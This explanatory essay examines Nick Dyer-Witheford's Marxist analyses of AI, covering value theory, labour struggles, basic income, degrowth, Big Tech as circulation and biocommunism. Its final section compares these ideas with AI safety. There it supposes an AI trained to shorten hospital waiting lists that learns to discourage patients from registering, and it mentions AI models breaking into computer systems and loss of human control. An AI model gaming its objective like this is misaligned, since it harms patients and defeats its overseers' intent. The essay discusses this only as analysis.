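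Wright had defended Marx's premise in the Marxist magazine Cosmonaut in 2021. He imagines a taxi firm replacing its drivers with robots that cost the same and drive the same way. The firm's profits don't change, which seems to refute Marx. Wright answers that Marx was explaining changes in profit. When customers start wanting restaurant meals delivered, human drivers notice and start delivering them, while the robots keep driving passengers. He concludes that only people can find new ways to raise profits in any kind of work. But he accepts that future machines might also notice such opportunities and produce surplus value, at least for a time.

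Two years later, Ross (2023) tried to defend Marx without that concession in another article in the magazine, *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Ross argues that a machine's abilities don't determine whether it creates value. If a robot makes goods worth more than the robot costs, investors will build more robots until the price of the goods falls to that cost. A robot that could maintain and copy itself would drive the price of its goods to zero. A firm with a monopoly on the robot could charge more, but Ross says it would only be taking profit from its competitors.

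The dispute therefore depends on why labour creates value. If the reason is what workers can do, then whether an AGI can create value depends on what engineers can build, and Wright has more or less conceded the point in advance. If the reason is that workers must sell their time, as Ross thinks, the answer depends on property law, and an AGI creates value only once someone lets it own itself. The self-ownership condition in *Inhuman Power* puts the book nearer to Ross than its discussion of creative machines suggests. It also makes the waged AGI the least convincing part of the book, since a company that can own and copy a machine has no obvious reason to employ it instead.

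This should not reassure anyone who lives on a wage. Ross's monopolist takes profit from competitors who still employ people, and his argument doesn't cover what happens once no such competitors remain. Owners of machines that could make everything could live well and keep everyone else out without surplus value in Marx's sense. A strict Marxist might say that capitalism had ended at that point, but people without an income would be no better off.

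### What reviewers and other Marxists made of it

Reviewers liked the first chapter best or praised the book's method, and said little about its value theory. Khreiche found the idea of AI as infrastructure "cogent" because it connects gig work, online piecework and ordinary use of the big platforms. He thought the book used science fiction only as illustration, while Bozkurt (2023), in a review also titled *Inhuman Power*, considered the science fiction one of its strengths. Both wanted more on climate, which the book covers mainly in its conclusion. A Spanish translation, *Poder inhumano*, came out in Buenos Aires in 2024.

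Socialist Project's announcement of the book's Toronto launch is much less cautious than the book's introduction. It describes AI as an "ultimate weapon for capital" that, unless there is a communist revolution, will make humanity obsolete or turn people into enhanced wage workers "until the heat death of the universe". The introduction acknowledges that the whole enterprise might "stagnate, stall out and implode".

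Marxists still disagree about whether AGI is possible at all. In *Labour, Machines and Energy in Capital's Ecology* (April 2026), Larry Lohmann dismisses as propaganda the claim that companies could reach it through "scaling", or building larger models with more data and computing power. In a Bianet interview, he calls the AGI project "hopeless, insane" because it tries to replace billions of years of biological and social evolution with processors and electricity. He also says that AI is what Marx called dead labour, past work stored in machines, and can't replace living labour because capital needs both. This second argument is about profit, so it may show that full automation would be bad for capitalists as a class, but not that it is technically impossible. Marx himself thought competition pushes firms to do things that harm them collectively.

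Villarreal (2026), in *Marxism in the Age of AI*, published in October, takes the other side. He complains that the socialist press treats AGI as marketing, and cites an autumn 2025 editorial in the magazine *n+1* that predicted progress would stall. Since then, he points out, AI models have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades and have broken into real computer systems. He grants that they mostly combined known techniques, and he thinks there is an investment bubble. But machines couldn't do these things a year earlier, and he stands by his 2023 forecast of AGI by 2040. On present evidence, Villarreal's position is stronger. Lohmann's appeal to evolution doesn't explain why a machine would have to repeat all of evolution to match its results, and the models have kept improving.

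### The 2019 claims in late 2026

Dyer-Witheford told DigiLabour that general AI was still "science fiction", which was a fair description in 2019. Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. An agent that falls short on more than half of these projects is not an AGI, and the index covers only remote computer work. Still, "science fiction" no longer fits, and giving AGI a whole chapter in 2019 looks like a better decision now than it did to readers who thought the subject fanciful.

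His expectation that a few companies would own AI has held up well for data centres. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which are four of the five American firms on his list, counting parent companies, spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). They plan to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Control of the models is less settled. Two of the three leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not on the list, and Anthropic did not yet exist.

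Anyone can also download models that are nearly as good. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (December 2026) puts the best of them, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. This weakens the idea that a few firms own the means of cognition, though less than it seems to, because people need chips to run and improve a free model. The Business Times (November 2026) reports that Kimi's maker, Moonshot, expects to take twice as long between major releases if new American rules cut off its access to foreign data centres. As the book's account of open source would lead one to expect, the best American open model, about six months behind, comes from a company that also rents out computing power, Amazon.

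The "slow tsunami" is harder to judge. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America (December 2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Goldman also estimates that data-centre construction employs 319,000 more people than the earlier trend would suggest. Companies may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, and the count leaves out people they never hired.

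These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse of employment. They are about equally consistent with a slow tsunami and with the economists' view that new jobs replace old ones. Goldman does see AI reducing employment in customer service. In 2019 Dyer-Witheford expected AI to threaten jobs in industries "from transportation to call centers", though in the medium term rather than at once.

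## What does he think should be done about AI?

Dyer-Witheford's first answer was to look at the fights people had already started. *Inhuman Power* describes a "heptagon of struggles", seven conflicts around AI that were under way by 2019. He went through them for DigiLabour:

| Struggle | Who is fighting, and over what |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic management | Warehouse staff, couriers, drivers and online "click-workers" resist software that watches them, speeds up their work and holds down their pay |
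| Tech workers' protests | Employees in Silicon Valley and elsewhere object to building AI for the US military, immigration authorities and border police |
| Surveillance | Campaigners active since the Snowden leaks now also face facial recognition |
| Discrimination | Activists challenge race and gender bias in software for hiring, policing and welfare |
| Smart cities | Local movements oppose technology firms' plans to control city data, which would give the firms power over urban planning |
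| Leaving social networks | Users quit after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy exploited Facebook data for political advertising |
| The "techlash" | Critics of the largest firms call for regulation, antitrust action or other forms of ownership |

A meal-delivery app, for example, offers a courier each job at a price, tracks her on the way and scores her afterwards. If she turns down a low offer, another courier may accept it, and the company learns how little it needs to pay. But if most couriers in her district log off together at dinner time, the food goes cold and the company has to offer more. In terms of class composition, the way the app organises her work is the technical side, and the couriers' joint log-off is the start of the political side.

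She would probably ask for better pay and a manager she can talk to, and might never mention machine learning. Dyer-Witheford likewise says that none of the seven conflicts necessarily has AI as its main target. He calls corporate AI an "invisible attractor" around which they form, and thinks heavy job losses could intensify them.

A common opponent is a weak basis for an alliance, though. An engineer who refuses military contracts may be very well paid to write the courier's software. In 1999 Dyer-Witheford would have expected computer networks to unite them. In 2019 he recommended new workers' inquiries, in which researchers study conditions at work, and campaigns for access to the algorithms behind social media. Both would help people understand what they oppose, but neither shows how the seven conflicts would combine into a single movement.

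### Why not AI and a basic income?

Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors reject one programme that might unite people, the left accelerationist proposal to let machines do the work and pay everyone a universal basic income, a regular sum with no conditions attached. He told DigiLabour that it would leave "an entirely disempowered proletariat" in a market system whose owners had gained "god-like powers".

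Suppose delivery robots replace a courier and the government pays her $2,000 a month. She still rents her flat and buys her food from private companies, which can raise their prices. If the government later cuts the payment to $1,500, she can't strike, because nobody needs her work. She can still vote, which he doesn't discuss in the interview, and pensioners in many countries have protected their incomes by voting. No one knows how well that would work against companies as powerful as the ones he imagines.

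The accelerationists can fairly object to this criticism. The Stanford Daily's *Speculations on post-work* explains that Srnicek and Williams treat basic income as one of four parts of a post-work programme, along with full automation, a shorter working week and a weaker work ethic. They say the left's version of basic income must come with other measures. They also expect it to strengthen workers, since people who can live without a job can refuse a bad one. That is true while employers have jobs to fill, but full automation would remove both the jobs and the workers' bargaining power.

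So Dyer-Witheford's objection holds against any basic income that leaves ownership as it is, but it has much less force against a payment funded by publicly owned AI systems. According to Bozkurt's summary of the book's conclusion, Dyer-Witheford and his colleagues wanted something similar. They called for collective ownership, with workers and other subordinate groups helping to build and regulate AI.

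### A disagreement among the authors

That conclusion, "Communist AI", takes up an old argument on the left about whether people can put machines designed for capitalism to other uses. Khreiche reports that the three authors think the attempt is necessary but difficult, because only capitalism has a built-in drive to recruit workers, replace them with machines and speed up markets. They did not agree on what a communist society should do with AI.

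Steinhoff and Kjøsen are interested in transhumanism, a movement that wants to use technology to end ageing and greatly extend human abilities. Most transhumanists today are friendly to capitalism. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects machines to transform even death, yet still sees a need for "business models" afterwards. In their introduction to a 2021 special issue of the journal New Proposals, Steinhoff and Kjøsen argue that transhumanism's link with capitalism is a historical accident. They point to early socialists with similar ambitions, such as the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, and to passages where Marx looks forward to overcoming natural limits.

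They are just as critical of left accelerationists, who in their view borrowed the transhumanists' images of the future but dropped the conflict between capital and labour. In his own article, Steinhoff argues that Marxism is inherently transhumanist because it does not treat nature, including human nature, as fixed. Jeff Noonan objects in the same issue that transhumanists hope to escape the limits of organic life, while Marxists hope to end class oppression.

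Dyer-Witheford leans towards degrowth, a planned and fair reduction of production and consumption in rich countries. He told DigiLabour that a socialism committed to endless growth would need more and more AI, partly to repair the environmental damage growth causes, and so might make people obsolete anyway. He would level wealth across the world, scale economies down region by region, and give people democratic control over workplaces and scientific research. These changes might reduce reliance on AI, or at least let people discuss whether to adopt it. He calls that last proposal "a personal opinion", which his co-authors had not fully worked out with him or endorsed.

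He thought such a programme would need something like an alliance between the climate activists of Extinction Rebellion, France's *gilets jaunes* (yellow vests) and the *gilets noirs*, a movement of undocumented migrants. He admitted the examples were controversial and rather Eurocentric. The yellow vests, who first protested against a fuel tax, would also be awkward allies for climate activists.

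### Big Tech and the circuit of capital

He developed the case for degrowth with a new co-author, Alessandra Mularoni, a doctoral student at his faculty. In *Cybernetic Circulation Complex* (2025), they use the title as their name for the American technology sector led by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. They claim these companies mainly speed up the circulation of goods and money, and do much less to produce goods.

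Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni (2025), in *Diagrams of Cybernetic Circulation*, start from Marx's circuit, M – C … P … C′ – M′. The last step, C′ – M′, is the sale, and until it happens the firm can't reinvest its surplus value. Faster selling can therefore have the same effect as more production. Suppose a kettle maker starts each round with $100,000 and gains $10,000 in surplus value when the kettles sell. It first sells through shops, then through Amazon:

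| Sales route | Time to make | Time to sell | Rounds a year | Surplus value a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops | 2 months | 4 months | 2 | $20,000 |
| Amazon | 2 months | 1 month | 4 | $40,000 |

The extra $20,000 still comes from labour, because the same $100,000 now pays for eight months of production a year instead of four. If demand for kettles hasn't grown, the firm can make the same number as before with half the money tied up. Either way, it can afford to pay Amazon a share.

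Amazon also operates elsewhere in the circuit. Its smart speakers collect data in people's homes, people do tiny paid tasks on its Mechanical Turk website, and its data centres serve other businesses, including banks. Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni quote the scholar Charmaine Chua's remark that its warehouses "produce nothing but deliver everything". Dyer-Witheford has moved away from Negri and towards his old critics at Aufheben on where value comes from.

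In his review of *Cybernetic Circulation Complex*, Cole Sansom (2026) finds this a better explanation of Big Tech's wealth than Yanis Varoufakis and Jodi Dean's claim that the economy is moving beyond capitalism. But he thinks Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni sometimes blur the difference between Meta, which fits the model well, and Apple, which sells many physical products.

They had replied to this objection in *Diagrams* four months before the review. They say even Big Tech's products are machines for circulation, because a smartphone is a shopping device and a data centre manages transactions. They compare these products with the railways of Marx's day, which turned moving goods into an industry of its own. The comparison helps their case with Amazon, but people also use phones to take photographs and talk to their families. Sansom has the stronger argument here, because if a product counts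 as circulation whenever someone can shop with it, hardly any electronic product could count against the theory.

Their account of AI has a similar difficulty. They call AI a circulation technology because companies such as Google and Uber used it to run search and ride-hailing, and because chatbots learnt from data that Big Tech had collected. In what they call a "strange loop", companies now sell AI as a product and buyers put it back into production. The term "circulation technology" describes AI's origins well, but it fits less well now that AI agents complete freelance projects, because those agents are producing something.

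At the end of the book, Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni also consider whether generative AI "will simply not work out", because chatbots make up answers or get worse when they are trained on other AIs' output. The models have kept improving since. Investors could still have paid too much for them, so the financial bubble the book describes remains possible.

### Biocommunism

Their alternative is biocommunism, a word Dyer-Witheford had used since the early 2000s. It appears next to "singularity capitalism" in his essay *Digital labour, species-becoming and the global worker*, where he discusses how networks and biotechnology might change the human species. In the Future Histories podcast episode *Nick Dyer-Witheford on Biocommunism* (2022), it means a communism that grows out of the catastrophes capital inflicts on life. Højme's *On the Possibilities for Future communisms* (2023) proposes basing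 the idea on the suffering of individuals and less on the species as a whole.

Dyer-Witheford explained the change in a 2023 conversation with Hansen and Leonardi, two Marxists who work on degrowth. He no longer thinks workers can simply take over capitalism's machinery, because the good and the harm it does are too closely joined. Industry has reduced extreme poverty while overheating the planet. He would limit incomes, tax the consumption of the global rich, ration energy worldwide and change what people eat. He still wants research into cleaner technology, but doubts it will arrive in time to make these measures unnecessary.

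Computers would help to run this economy, an idea he calls "high-tech de-growth". In the 2025 book, planners would count the labour that the digital networks themselves require and the environmental damage they cause. If a region had a fixed electricity ration and its data centre used a tenth of it, planners might keep the programs that track epidemics and switch off the ones that target advertisements. They could also expand services that people needed more of. Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni argue that antitrust law alone can't achieve this, presumably because several smaller advertising companies would still compete to sell more.

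Sansom finds the proposal "too neat", because software that allocates goods and jobs can be biased. This is a serious problem for Dyer-Witheford in particular, because his seven struggles included protests against biased software in welfare systems, and a planning system would make similar decisions about everybody. He and Mularoni want communal decision-making in place of billionaire owners. That would give people somewhere to complain, but a majority can also vote for rules that treat a minority badly.

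Another common objection to degrowth is that some two billion people live in misery and need more. Dyer-Witheford raised it in 2023, quoting the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson, and Emanuele Leonardi answered that rich countries should consume less so that poor ones can use more. Bue Rübner Hansen raised a harder problem. Degrowth writers have argued that an orderly end to growth is necessary and desirable, he said, but this doesn't prove it is possible. He expects few people to give up growth while it provides their jobs and welfare, unless they also get secure housing, land and utilities under social ownership. That makes degrowth depend on a revolution, and left accelerationists could reasonably call this a bigger gamble than theirs.

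### How this compares with AI safety

In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", whose list of enemies included "existential risk" and "degrowth". In *A Spectre Haunts the Planet*, the preface to their book, Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni (2025) cheerfully admit to being communists. They also share a fear with the AI safety researchers on the same list, who worry that people could lose control to machines more capable than themselves. In 2019 Dyer-Witheford had warned DigiLabour of a capitalist-directed "singularity", a point where machines overtake people, that would create "a successor-species rendering humankind obsolete".

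Safety researchers usually trace the danger to a system that has learnt the wrong goals and pursues them against its makers' wishes, while Dyer-Witheford traces it to companies that must automate or lose to their rivals. For example, a delivery company might ask its AI to cut costs. The AI does as asked, replacing the couriers and then most of the managers, and competitors do the same to survive. None of these AIs has a mistaken goal, yet people have lost control of the economy they live in. Better alignment, in the sense of making an AI pursue its developers' intended goals, would not help them.

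Ending competition for profit would not remove the other danger either, that an AI learns to do something its developers did not intend. A public planning agency could train an AI to shorten hospital waiting lists and find that it had learnt to discourage patients from registering. Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni expect biocommunist AI to be different because people would train it on other problems and other data, with care as its main purpose. Safety researchers doubt that training an AI for a purpose ensures that it will serve that purpose. Many of them also worry about races between companies, so both explanations can be right.

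The 2025 book is closer to the concerns of the AI safety field than the 2019 interview was. It predicts "runaway dynamics" in systems nobody understands, with random payouts, industrial shutdowns and huge security breaches becoming as familiar as storms. The recent break-ins by AI models fit that prediction, though they are not yet routine.

Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni also say that biocommunist AI would have to be "human aligned", at least enough to rule out threats to human existence. They suspect that the companies asking for regulation want protection from lawsuits and a licensing system that keeps smaller rivals out. They are just as critical of people who want AI to develop without guardrails, which they regard as a demand for an unrestrained free market. A licensing rule that suits Google could still prevent an accident, even if their suspicion of the companies is justified. Dyer-Witheford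 does not appear to have said publicly whether he would support a pause in AI development.

If AIs turned out to be something like living minds, which they call "a very big if", they suggest that biocommunists might let the AIs develop harmlessly for no human purpose. This goes further than most safety researchers would like. "No intelligence should be enslaved to writing advertisements for JPMorgan", they write. The idea is generous but hard to fit into a plan that rations energy and counts the environmental impact of every network.
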